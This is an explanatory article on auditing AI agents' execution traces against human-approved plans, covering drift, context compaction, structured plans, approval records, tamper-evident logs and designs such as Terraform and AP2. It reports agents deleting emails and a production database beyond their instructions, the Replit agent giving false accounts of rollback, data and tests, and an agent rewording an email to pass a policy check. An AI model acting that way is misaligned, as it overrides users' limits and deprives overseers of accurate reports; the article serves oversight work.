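# Auditing the execution traces of AI agents against the plans humans approved

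## Why approved plans and executed actions come apart

An AI agent is a language model (software trained to produce text) that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools to query databases, edit files and send messages. Many agents first write a plan, which a person reads and approves before the agent starts. Once the agent has finished, an audit of the execution trace checks whether the agent did what that person approved. This is worth checking because often nobody watches the agent work.

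### An approval and a run

Take an imaginary accounts officer who asks an agent to chase overdue invoices. The agent replies with a plan:

1. Pull every invoice more than 60 days overdue from the accounting system.
2. Check each one against this week's bank receipts.
3. Draft a reminder to each customer who still owes money.
4. Save the drafts in a shared folder for the officer to read. Send nothing.

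She reads it, clicks "approve" and goes to a meeting. Those steps and the limit at the end are the approved plan, meaning the last version a person accepted before the agent acted. The approval record is the stored evidence of who approved which version, when, and what the screen showed them.

While she is away, the agent makes a series of tool calls. A tool call is a request to outside software, and its arguments are the details of the request, such as "unpaid invoices, older than 60 days". The accounting system returns a list, and the model reads it before making the next call. A run is one execution of the task from start to finish. The execution trace is the time-ordered record of that run, including the tool calls and their results.

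Suppose the trace shows that the agent fetched the bank receipts before the invoices and emailed eleven reminders directly to customers. Both are departures, meaning any differences between the approved plan and the trace, harmless or not. Only the emails are drift, which is a departure that goes beyond what the approval authorised. The officer would not care about the order of the two look-ups, but she had expressly ruled out sending reminders. If auditors report every departure as a violation, she will have to read through many trivial findings. Auditors who check only for harm will miss the emails whenever the customers don't mind them.

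### The approval covers a description

The officer approved a text before any tool calls existed, and the software may have nothing that ties those calls to the text. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repair software under a plan written into their instructions, and describes such a plan as only advisory. At each step the model picks its next action based on everything in its context at that point, and the plan is one item among many.

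This leaves approval open to Goodhart's law. In Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the law with an apocryphal story about a nail factory. The factory made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, and huge, useless ones when it was set by weight.

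A reviewer's approval is a measure of the same sort, since it stands in for good conduct later. At first, trying to win approval may well improve conduct too, because a better plan is often better thought out. Problems arise when the pressure to win approval grows. Suppose a developer trains a model on reviewers' approvals, and let *y* be the text of the plan and *b* the behaviour that follows. The reviewers see only *y*, so the reward is a function *R*(*y*), which has the same value whether or not the agent later keeps to the limit. Training then pushes *y* towards whatever reviewers accept and puts no direct pressure on *b*. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) makes a formal argument of this kind and concludes that, given its assumptions, the disconnect between reward and conduct is structural rather than an accident of one badly tuned system.

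Developers train models on human judgement indirectly. They collect people's preferences, fit a reward model that predicts them, and optimise the agent against the prediction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which this optimisation kept raising the reward model's score while true quality peaked and then fell. The experiment was synthetic, with "true quality" measured by another fixed model standing in for human labels, so extending the result to plan approval is an inference. It assumes only that the reviewer sees nothing but text and that the process gains from the reviewer's consent. Even without training, an agent that redrafts a rejected plan until some version passes is under the same pressure, and it may change only the wording without anyone intending to deceive.

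### Four routes to a gap

On a long run, the agent can lose the plan. A language model works from the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and everything the agent reads during the run is added to the same window as the plan. Accuracy drops as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still present, an effect *Slipstream* (2026) discusses as "context rot". Near the limit, or well before it, the software running the agent usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent may have no record of it left.

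In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent started deleting emails. Stop commands from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. *Incident 1542* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, relies on a single press report of the same account, so it does not independently confirm Yue's explanation.

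*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which an agent acted without approval after its context was compacted. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and was told "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the researchers compacted it and sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The compacted summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. It had also dropped the instruction in 47 sessions with no deletions, where a check of the inbox would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13, so forgetting was not the only cause, at least for the one model they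 tried.

Summaries also lose some kinds of instruction much more often than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used language models to extract 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and to check which survived the next summary. The summaries lost about 6% of requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Their explanation is that an agent can rediscover what it is building by re-reading its own files, whereas "don't touch that" exists only in the conversation. An agent can lose the limits in an approved plan in the same way unless somebody stores them where it will read them again.

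Sometimes the agent leaves the plan for good reason. Replanning is the agent's revision of its plan during the run in response to what it finds, and some agents do it after every step by design. The standard plan in the study by Liu and colleagues was to find the bug, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code and validate the patch. One model, GPT-5 mini, often skipped the reproducing test on easier bugs, where the bug report probably contained enough to locate the fault. In other cases obedience did the harm: the agent wrote a faulty test and then went round in circles trying to satisfy it, while the same model with no plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. (It may have seen the answer in training, as the researchers point out.)

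If the bank feed is down, the invoice agent might check receipts in the ledger instead. This is sensible, but it is still a departure from the plan because the officer never approved the change. If the agent had asked and she had agreed, the revision would have become the approved plan, and there would be no departure to report.

A plan can also be too vague to rule out much. If the officer had approved "resolve the overdue invoices", then sending reminders, offering discounts and writing off debts would all arguably fit. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of levels, in which people authorise tasks, software permissions apply to single operations, and harm shows up in outcomes. In Huang's example, an Amazon coding tool chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. No one had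 authorised that decision, although engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding.

Huang proposes that an instruction is a task only if someone can formally specify its expected outcome, and is otherwise a licence. This test is strict, and a good deal of ordinary office work would fail it. Vagueness also doesn't explain every case in the essay. One investor wrote his key constraints in capital letters, but his Replit coding agent still deleted 1,206 executive records, which looks more like drift. Vague plans are still a problem for audits, because hardly any action can contradict them. A clean result against a vague plan is therefore very weak evidence that the agent complied.

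Finally, an agent's actions may differ from its plan because the plan was written to be accepted. *The Compliance Gap* gives the example "I will read each file individually", which reassures a reviewer but doesn't establish what the agent does. The agent may open the files one at a time or fetch them all in a single batched call, and nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text which had happened. The tool calls would show which it was, but not why, because a missing step looks much the same in the trace whether the agent lost the plan, improved on it or was never disposed to follow it. To find the cause, an auditor has to look at what surrounds the missing step, such as whether the agent's context was compacted just before it.

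### Checks before, during and after the run

A person, or software acting for one, can check an agent's actions against the approved plan at different times, and the timing largely determines what the check can do.

| Check | What it works on | What it can prevent | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the plan, before the run | The text of the plan | The whole run, by refusal | Any actual conduct |
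| Blocking, during the run | Each tool call as it comes, perhaps with the calls before it | The call in question | Later calls, and effects that take time to appear |
| Audit, after the run | The whole trace and its effects | Nothing in that run | Whatever nobody recorded |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aegis, a filter that examines each tool call before it executes. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, while adding a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. Those attacks were recognisable from the call itself, which is often not true of drift from an approved plan.

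Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and sends an email on behalf of a member of staff. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. Each event looks fine by itself, since the block worked and the person consented, but together they raise the possibility that the agent reworded the email to get past the check. A filter that stores earlier calls might have detected the retry, but it would have run before the complaint. Only a check made afterwards can examine the whole sequence and its effects, and only if the log includes the blocked attempt.

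An audit after the run cannot prevent the actions it examines. An audit of Yue's inbox could have listed every deleted message and found the point where the instruction vanished, but it would not have stopped any of the deletions. Its findings can help people identify what to restore and set narrower permissions or a tighter plan for the next run. An organisation still needs a control that blocks irreversible actions before they happen.

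### Following the plan and completing the task

Plan fidelity is a score for how closely the executed actions follow the approved plan. Task success is whether the run produced the result the person wanted. Auditors need to keep them separate because a run can have one without the other. The invoice agent could break the plan but still send eleven polite, accurate reminders and bring the money in by Friday. It could also carry out all four steps exactly and leave a folder of stern letters to customers whose invoices are in dispute, because the plan didn't mention disputes.

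In testing, agents often complete a task but break rules along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, each with written policies. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as misstating a policy or disregarding what the customer had asked for. They call this "corrupt success", and it means a success rate can hide many violations. GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the models tested. It judged them against company policy and proper treatment of the customer, so the range doesn't estimate how often agents depart from approved plans.

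In the bug-repair study, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that for two of the four models they tested, runs that fixed the bug had followed the plan significantly more closely than runs that did not. GPT-5 mini kept closest to the plan on the hardest bugs, so its successful runs tended to follow the plan less closely than its failed ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Agents tended to do worse with a plan missing an essential step than with no plan at all.

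*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of a plan separately from the agent's adherence to it, because final success does not show whether an agent strayed from a sound plan or faithfully executed a poor one. The two problems also need different remedies. After the run with the disputed invoices, the officer needs a plan that mentions disputes, and tighter controls on the agent would fix nothing.

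## Recording the approved plan so that a run can be checked against it

Agents usually write their plans in ordinary prose, which people read easily but which leaves too much open for an audit. Take an agent that has to remove duplicate customer records from a company's database. It proposes five steps, and the data manager approves them:

- A. Back up the customer table.
- B. Find the duplicates.
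- C. Write the list of duplicates to a file.
- D. Delete the listed rows, at most 200.
- E. Check the count.

This is much better than "clean up the customer data", because it puts the steps in order and sets a numerical limit. But suppose the trace shows that the agent treated any two people with the same surname and postcode as one customer. Step B doesn't define a duplicate, so the auditor can't call this a departure from the plan. The plan also leaves open whether the limit of 200 applies to each delete command or to the whole run, whether the agent may later delete the backup to save space, and what it should do if it finds 350 duplicates. The manager probably had a view on all of these, but she didn't write it down.

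### The same plan in structured form

A structured plan is divided into fields that a person or a program can check one at a time. Each step lists a permitted tool, the resources the agent may use it on (tables, files, email addresses) and limits on the arguments. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising agents, describes a similar structure called a task contract. It specifies which actions may affect which resources, with which arguments and how many times.

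The customer-records plan might look like this:

| Step | Permitted tool | Permitted resources | Limits on arguments | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Back up the table | Copy table | Customer table (read), backup table (create) | All rows | The backup matches the customer table |
| B. Find duplicates | Read-only query | Customer table | Duplicates share an email address and a date of birth; keep the oldest record | None |
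| C. Write the list to a file | Write file | One named file | Record numbers found in B, nothing else | The file holds one number per row to delete |
| D. Delete the listed rows | Delete rows | Customer table | Only numbers in the file; at most 200 rows over the whole run | The listed rows are gone |
| E. Check the count | Read-only query | Customer table, backup table | Counting only | None |

Some terms apply to the whole run:

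- Order: A and C before D, B before C, and E last. A and B may come in either order.
- Forbidden effects: changes to any other table, changes to the backup once it exists, messages to customers, copies of the data outside the company's systems.
- Expected end state: the customer table holds every record in the backup except the listed ones.
- Stop and ask if: the backup fails, the list has more than 200 entries, the count in E is wrong, or the work needs a tool or resource that the plan doesn't name.

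The order follows from what each step needs. Deleting rows requires a list of them and is safe only once a backup exists. AI planning has long described actions this way, by the conditions they require and the effects they produce. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces the idea to a system called STRIPS and to PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which later standardised the notation.

The end state needs more care than step E suggests. Let *K* be the set of record numbers in the backup, *L* the set on the list and *T* the set left in the customer table. Step E checks only that the numbers add up:

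|*T*| = |*K*| − |*L*|

An agent that deleted 150 wrong rows instead of the 150 listed ones would pass a check that only counts rows. The plan's end state is the stronger condition *T* = *K* \ *L*, meaning that exactly the listed records are gone. This condition still gives a false alarm if a colleague adds a customer during the run, so the auditor also needs to know what else changed the table.

Limits on quantity have to count effects rather than calls. Under *Agenra*, a message with two recipients uses two permitted sends, even if the two addresses are identical. *Agenra* also checks every effect against two lists, one of what the user permits and one of the most the application allows. If the user permits two sends and the application permits one, the software rejects the second. Auditors of such a system should record both lists, because a blocked call may have been within what the manager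 approved.

### Tasks, operations and outcomes

The limit for the whole run matters because, as Huang describes, people authorise tasks, software permits single operations, and harm appears in outcomes. Huang imagines an approval record that shows forty-seven green lights but contains no information about where they lead. If each one allowed the agent to delete five customer records, the agent would have deleted 235 in total. The run would have broken its limit of 200 even though each operation was far below it.

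*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that someone who approves actions one at a time during a run can't see when the latest one completes something they had forbidden. A full log reveals this only if a reviewer pieces the sequence together. The paper proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where the data came from and shows the approver what the pending action would do in combination with the earlier ones. When the paper's monitor was used as a gate before execution, agents caused far fewer unsafe effects.

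Huang would go further and specify the outcome in advance, citing a Google DeepMind framework under which nobody should assign a task unless software can verify its outcome automatically. The expected end state in the customer plan is a modest version of this, but it covers only outcomes that somebody thought of. For example, the newer of two duplicate records might hold a customer's request not to receive sales calls. The agent deletes that record as planned, every check passes, and a salesperson calls the customer the next week. Because the agent caused this harm while following the plan, the remedy is a better plan.

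The level of the instruction also probably doesn't explain all of Huang's cases. Huang treats Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, to suggest deletions and take no action until told, as a formal specification of the outcome, but it reads more like a clear ban on certain operations. The instruction failed because the software lost it, as Huang acknowledges, so writing it at another level would not have helped.

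### Translating prose into fields

The obvious way to turn the agent's prose into the structured version is to use another language model. The evidence on how well this works is discouraging, though some of it is old. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents may do, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Its main figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates a description of a planning problem into PDDL and a program checks whether the result is equivalent to a known correct version. GPT-4o, given no examples, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

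GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do much better. The fields above are also simpler than a full PDDL problem. The gap between valid form and correct meaning is the result most likely to carry over, because software can detect malformed text immediately but has no comparable test for meaning. Suppose the approved plan allows an agent to delete at most 200 rows in total, but a model records this as a limit on each delete command. The field is valid, and an agent could delete 150 rows twice without exceeding it. A program comparing the trace with this plan would report no violation, even though the agent deleted 300 rows. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, and it is arguably worse than having no check, because people rely on the result.

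They report that two remedies reduce such errors without eliminating them: using software that asks the user about ambiguous requirements, and breaking a complex requirement into simpler parts before translating it. They found no study with a rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. They also describe the weaknesses of their own review at length. One person did the original screening, a repeat search found ten eligible studies that the first had missed, and they rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims as "Very Low".

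The manager should therefore approve the structured plan itself, or a display that ordinary software generates from it. If she approves the prose and a model translates it afterwards, nobody has approved the text that the auditor uses. She can also test the fields on a few invented runs before relying on them. For example, a run that deletes 201 rows in two batches should fail.

### How strict to make the plan

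An audit cannot find a departure from a plan that allows every possible run. If the plan allows only one exact sequence of tool calls, nearly every run departs from it, because agents seldom do a job the same way twice. The table shows three wordings of step D applied to two runs.

| Wording of step D | Agent deletes 180 listed rows in two batches | Agent deletes 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| "Tidy up the duplicates" | Conforms | Conforms |
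| "Delete the listed rows, at most 200 over the whole run" | Conforms | Departs |
| "Delete the listed rows with a single command, in ascending order" | Departs | Departs |

Only the middle wording distinguishes the run the manager would accept from the one she would not. The strictest wording catches the deletion of 1,000 rows, but that finding would appear among dozens about batches and sort order.

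A reasonable rule is to be strict about effects and relaxed about method. Deletions, payments, messages and changes to permissions deserve exact limits, while the agent can usually choose how to read and search. Some reading also needs limits, such as reading confidential files, because the reading is itself the effect that matters. Too much detail in the plan also affects the work. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the coding agent kept working on a faulty test without making progress because its plan required a test.

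Stricter wording also makes the agent ask for approval more often. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several tool calls may carry out one decision the user has approved, and that a new call needs no new approval if it stays within that decision's scope. Deleting 180 rows in two batches, for example, is one decision, but under the strictest wording the agent would have to ask again before the second batch. A manager who gets many such requests may stop reading them.

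### The approval record

The structured plan shows what the agent was allowed to do. The approval record shows that a particular person agreed to it. An imaginary record for the customer plan could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approval identifier | 0412 |
| Plan and version | Customer duplicates, version 1 |
| Approver | The data manager, signed in to her own account |
| Time | 10:14 on 6 October 2026 |
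| What the screen showed | Stored copy of the full plan as displayed |
| Hash of the plan | 7c1e… |
| Hash of the displayed text | b09a… |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing "200" to "2000" gives a completely different one. With a sound method, nobody can in practice construct a second text with the same hash. The auditor recomputes the hash from the stored plan and compares it with the one in the approval record. If they differ, the plan or the record has changed since the approval. An agent that can rewrite both can make them match, so both should be stored where the agent has no permission to edit them.

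An extra space or a different field order also changes the hash, even though the plan means the same thing, so the software has to put the plan into one fixed form before hashing it. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for purchases by agents, requires a published standard form (RFC 8785) for this reason.

A matching hash shows which plan the person approved, but not what the agent did. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a prototype that uses a hash to stop anyone from reusing an authorisation for one plan with another. The prototype does not check whether the actions that run are those in the plan.

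The copy of the display matters because people approve what they see. If the approval box showed only the agent's summary, "Remove duplicates (backup first)", with the full plan behind a link, the hash of the full plan would match, but the manager could still fairly say that she never agreed to its definition of a duplicate.

### Linking the approval to the run

A company may run the same job every month under several versions of the plan. To match each run to the right version, the software that starts the agent should write the approval identifier and the plan version into the trace and repeat them with every tool call. The model shouldn't supply the identifier, because it could copy an old one from its context.

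Some designs record the link in more detail. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the tools away from the planning model. For each step, this model submits a short contract with a goal, a word-for-word quotation from the user and fields that set the scope. Ordinary software records and validates each contract. A smaller, trusted model then compares the contract with what the user wrote and produces the tool call. In the paper's tests, every object that changed under a contract was named in that contract's goal. When the planning model instead wrote its own commands and a reviewer checked them, its goals rarely named the objects. Contracts make a run easier to audit, but they did not reduce unauthorised actions in these tests.

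Approvals during the run amend the plan. Suppose the agent finds 230 duplicates in step B at 10:31. It stops, as the plan requires, and asks the manager. At 10:40 she approves version 2, which raises the limit to 230 for this list only. The auditor then judges every call before 10:40 against version 1 and every later call against version 2. If the agent had deleted all 230 rows at 10:35, that would still be drift despite her approval five minutes later, although the approval might show that she didn't mind. The record should also include refusals, because an agent carrying out a refused action in another form is one of the more serious things an auditor can find.

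An amendment to the plan has to record exactly what the person agreed to, or the details may change between the request for approval and the action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that stores a snapshot of any call that needs approval, including the tool, its arguments, the items affected and the assessed risk. The agent can do other work while it waits. Once the person approves, the software resumes from the snapshot, so the model can't rewrite the arguments.

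Agents don't always ask when they should. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to request confirmation before actions that affect the world, such as sending an email. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent did so in 91.0% of the relevant test cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions, the rate was 99.9% or higher. Newer agents may do better or worse, but an audit should not assume that the agent stopped everywhere the plan required it to. The plan should therefore state stopping conditions that an auditor can check in the trace, such as a list having more than 200 entries, rather than instructions like "Ask if unsure".

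### Two designs that bind execution to approval

Terraform is a HashiCorp program that sets up and changes servers, databases and other computing infrastructure. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that the program reads the infrastructure's current state, compares it with a written configuration and proposes changes. The user can save this plan to a file for colleagues to review, and later pass the file to a second command, which carries it out. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform performs the saved operations without asking for confirmation. The user can't add planning options at this stage because the file contains "the final results of those decisions".

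Terraform also checks that the plan is still current. Each snapshot of the infrastructure's state has a label for the series it belongs to and a serial number that goes up with every new snapshot. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the plan file contains both, and Terraform won't run the plan unless they exactly match those of the latest snapshot. Because this check compares snapshots, it would presumably miss a change that someone made by hand and Terraform had not yet recorded. An approval record for the customer plan could store something similar, such as the number of the last change to the table.

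The file is an incomplete approval record. Terraform treats passing the file as approval, and HashiCorp's description of the file's contents lists nothing that identifies who reviewed it. The file can also contain passwords and other sensitive data in readable form, so access should be restricted. In the thread *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, one user tried to reread a plan while it was being applied and got the "stale" error, which persisted after the run had stopped. Auditors should therefore keep a separate readable copy.

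The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, which confirmed the donation on April 28, 2026, as PPC Land, a trade news site, reported. The approval takes the form of digitally signed mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money. (Older AP2 documentation has a "Cart Mandate", a name that version 0.2 no longer uses.)

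If the user is present, the merchant signs the final checkout and the user approves it on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must work without any language model. The user signs a closed mandate that contains a hash of that checkout. If the price changes afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the mandate.

If the user is going to be away, she signs an open mandate containing constraints. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must first repeat back its interpretation of the request. When it finds tickets, it fills in a closed mandate and signs it with its own key, which the open mandate identifies. The merchant then checks the purchase against each constraint using deterministic software and returns a receipt. The agent may not present another open mandate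 until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected, which prevents it from making several purchases on one approval. If the merchant can't determine whether a constraint is met, it can return an "unresolved_constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the exact purchase.

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash, rechecks the constraints and matches the receipts to the mandates. This is very close to an audit of an approved plan. The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator obtains them.

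| | Terraform's saved plan | AP2, user present | AP2, user away | Customer-records plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | Exact changes | Exact purchase | Constraints on a purchase | Steps, limits and end state |
| What ties the action to it | Terraform executes the file itself | Hash of the checkout | Signed constraints and the agent's key | Approval identifier in the trace |
| Who stops a mismatch | Terraform | Merchant and payment firms | Merchant and payment firms | Nobody, unless the company adds a block |

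Neither design works unchanged for an agent with an open-ended task. Terraform finishes all its planning before anyone approves the plan, and no language model makes choices during execution. The customer agent can't know which rows it will delete until step B is done. Dantas and colleagues note that most deployed agents generate their plans as they go, so methods that need the whole plan in advance can't handle them.

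AP2 does allow for choices made later, but it governs only purchases, where the merchant has its own reasons to check. An agent working in a company database has no such counterparty. Each AP2 constraint must also come with a defined procedure for testing it. A ticket's price is easy to test, but "close to the main stage" can be tested only once somebody lists the acceptable seats, and AP2 leaves it to the agent's developers to decide how to turn the user's wishes into a mandate. The mandates also cover only the purchase itself, so an agent that read the user's private messages while looking for a delivery address could still present a valid mandate.

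Terraform's approach fits the customer plan best at step C, when the exact list of rows exists and nothing has been deleted. The manager could approve steps A to C first, then approve D and E together with the finished file, whose hash would go into the approval record. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests something similar, in which the agent explores under limited permissions and then asks separately for any wider ones. The manager would have to come back in the middle of the run, which may not be worth her time for 200 records with a good backup but probably is for deletions that nobody can undo.

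## Logging the run and keeping the log trustworthy

To compare a run with a structured plan, an auditor needs a record of what the agent did. Software can make that record in four places, and each place gives a different record of the same deletion.

### Four places to record

The agent's own transcript is the text that passed through the model: its instructions, the reasoning it wrote down, the tool calls it requested and the replies. No other record is likely to show why the agent did something, or that compaction removed a limit from its context. But the transcript mixes the agent's actions with its descriptions of them, and the software that runs the agent can usually shorten or discard the transcript.

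A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and relays calls. Aegis, the filter described earlier, works at this point. A gateway can record the exact arguments, the tool's reply and any call it blocked. It doesn't record actions that bypass it or what happens inside a call. For example, if the customer-records agent can run scripts, the gateway may record "run cleanup.py" but nothing about the rows the script deleted.

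Operating system and network logs can fill part of that gap. They can show that the script started, which files it opened and that it connected to the database server. If the connection was encrypted, they won't show what the script did on the server. They are also bulky, because they record a lot of activity unrelated to the agent.

A database can log its own changes, including which rows were deleted, when, and by which account. Of all the logs, this one records the effects of an agent's actions most directly. But it doesn't show who approved a change, and many databases don't log reads by default, so an agent could copy the whole customer table without leaving an entry.

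| Where | What it sees | What it misses | Can the agent usually alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | Instructions, stated reasons, requested calls | Effects that no reply mentioned, text lost in compaction | Often |
| Gateway | Exact calls and replies, blocked attempts | Calls that bypass it, actions inside a script | No, if it runs under a separate account |
| Operating system and network | Programs, files, connections | The meaning of what passed over a connection | Only with administrator rights |
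| Changed system | Actual changes and the account that made them | Reasons, approvals, often reading | Only with administrator rights |

At least one of these records must be kept where the agent can't write to it. An agent that can edit the only log can erase the record of a deletion. An agent could also destroy evidence without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by deleting old log files when told to free up disk space. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) bases its design on this separation. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's record of its own actions is useful, but it can't prove anything to an outsider who doesn't already trust the agent. In their design, each service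 also records the request as it arrived, and auditors check the central log against these records.

A revised version, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (September 2026), adds a cheaper arrangement in which each agent has its own log store and copies its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. The same party then operates both the agent and its store, which, according to the draft, requires more trust in that party.

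Keeping the log on another machine is not enough if the agent's account can turn off logging. For the customer-records job, a sensible minimum is a gateway log and the database's own log, both written under accounts that the agent can't use.

### The agent's account of its own work

The Replit deletion shows why an agent's report is not evidence. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

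The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces his account, in which the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He also complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports and had made false claims about a unit test (an automatic check on a small piece of code).

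Lemkin could have checked the claim about the rollback against Replit's documentation, which, as The Stack pointed out, stated that a rollback reverses database changes. The same passage stated that a rollback also reverts the conversation with the AI. Restoring the data could therefore have removed the agent's transcript from the project, which is a good reason to keep a copy where a rollback can't reach it.

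The agent also wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. This deserves less weight than a person's confession, which usually has consequences for them. It came from the same model that had just been wrong about the rollback, and its mention of panic doesn't establish what caused the deletion. The agent did delete production data, but the better evidence for that is a public statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

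The public account of the incident comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and later accounts contain errors. For example, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-monitor entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss". Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim that it had deleted a database. Auditors should routinely check such claims by querying the database, looking at the list of saved checkpoints and reading the test program's own output.

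### What a log entry needs

A log can list every action and still be useless if it leaves out the details. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. They measure action coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, separately from record fidelity, the share of required fields preserved for each action.

They also prove that if a rule needs a certain field and none of the relevant log entries contains it, the rule is undecidable from the log, meaning that the auditor can't conclude whether the agent complied. For example, checking the data manager's limit of 200 rows requires the number of rows that each call deleted. If the entries contain only "delete rows, success", the limit is undecidable no matter how many entries there are.

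The best way to choose the fields is therefore to go through the plan and ask what each limit needs. Take a run in which the agent found 180 duplicates. The gateway numbered its calls from 1 to 6: back up the table, find the duplicates, write the list, delete 100 rows, delete 80 rows, check the count. An imaginary entry for the second batch of step D could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
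|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 5 | Shows missing entries |
| Run identifier | run-2207 | Keeps this run apart from others |
| Time sent and answered | 10:36:02 and 10:36:03, 6 October 2026, gateway's clock | Order, and comparison with the approval |
| Acting agent | Customer-records agent, build 3.2, with the model's name and version | Who acted |
| On behalf of | The data manager | Whose authority |
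| Approval and plan version | 0412, version 1 | Which plan applies |
| Tool and resource | Delete rows, customer table, live database | Permitted tool and resource |
| Arguments | 80 record numbers, stored in full | Whether each row was on the list |
| Gateway's decision | Allowed | Shows refusals and retries |
| Result from the database | Success, 80 rows deleted | The limit of 200 |
| Database's request number | 99310 | Finds the same event in the database's log |
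| Source of the list | File written in entry 3 | What the call relied on |
| Hash of the previous entry | 52c8… | Shows later alterations |

The result field in a log entry has to come from the database's reply. If the agent fills it in, the entry is only as reliable as the agent's account. Failed and blocked calls need the same kind of entry, because otherwise a retry looks like a first attempt.

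### OpenTelemetry

A company can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. Axiom, which sells log storage, documents attributes such as `gen_ai.agent.id` for the agent and `gen_ai.conversation.id` for the session. Axiom includes tool arguments only "when available", so an auditor should check that the audited company's software records them.

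OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found that every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 altered them. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. As of May 2026 these conventions still had "Development" status. OpenTelemetry also tells existing software that uses version 1.36 or earlier not to switch versions by default, so two tools in the same company may record the same fact under different names. Each log should state which version it follows, because an auditor who searches for only one of the names will get an incomplete result with no warning.

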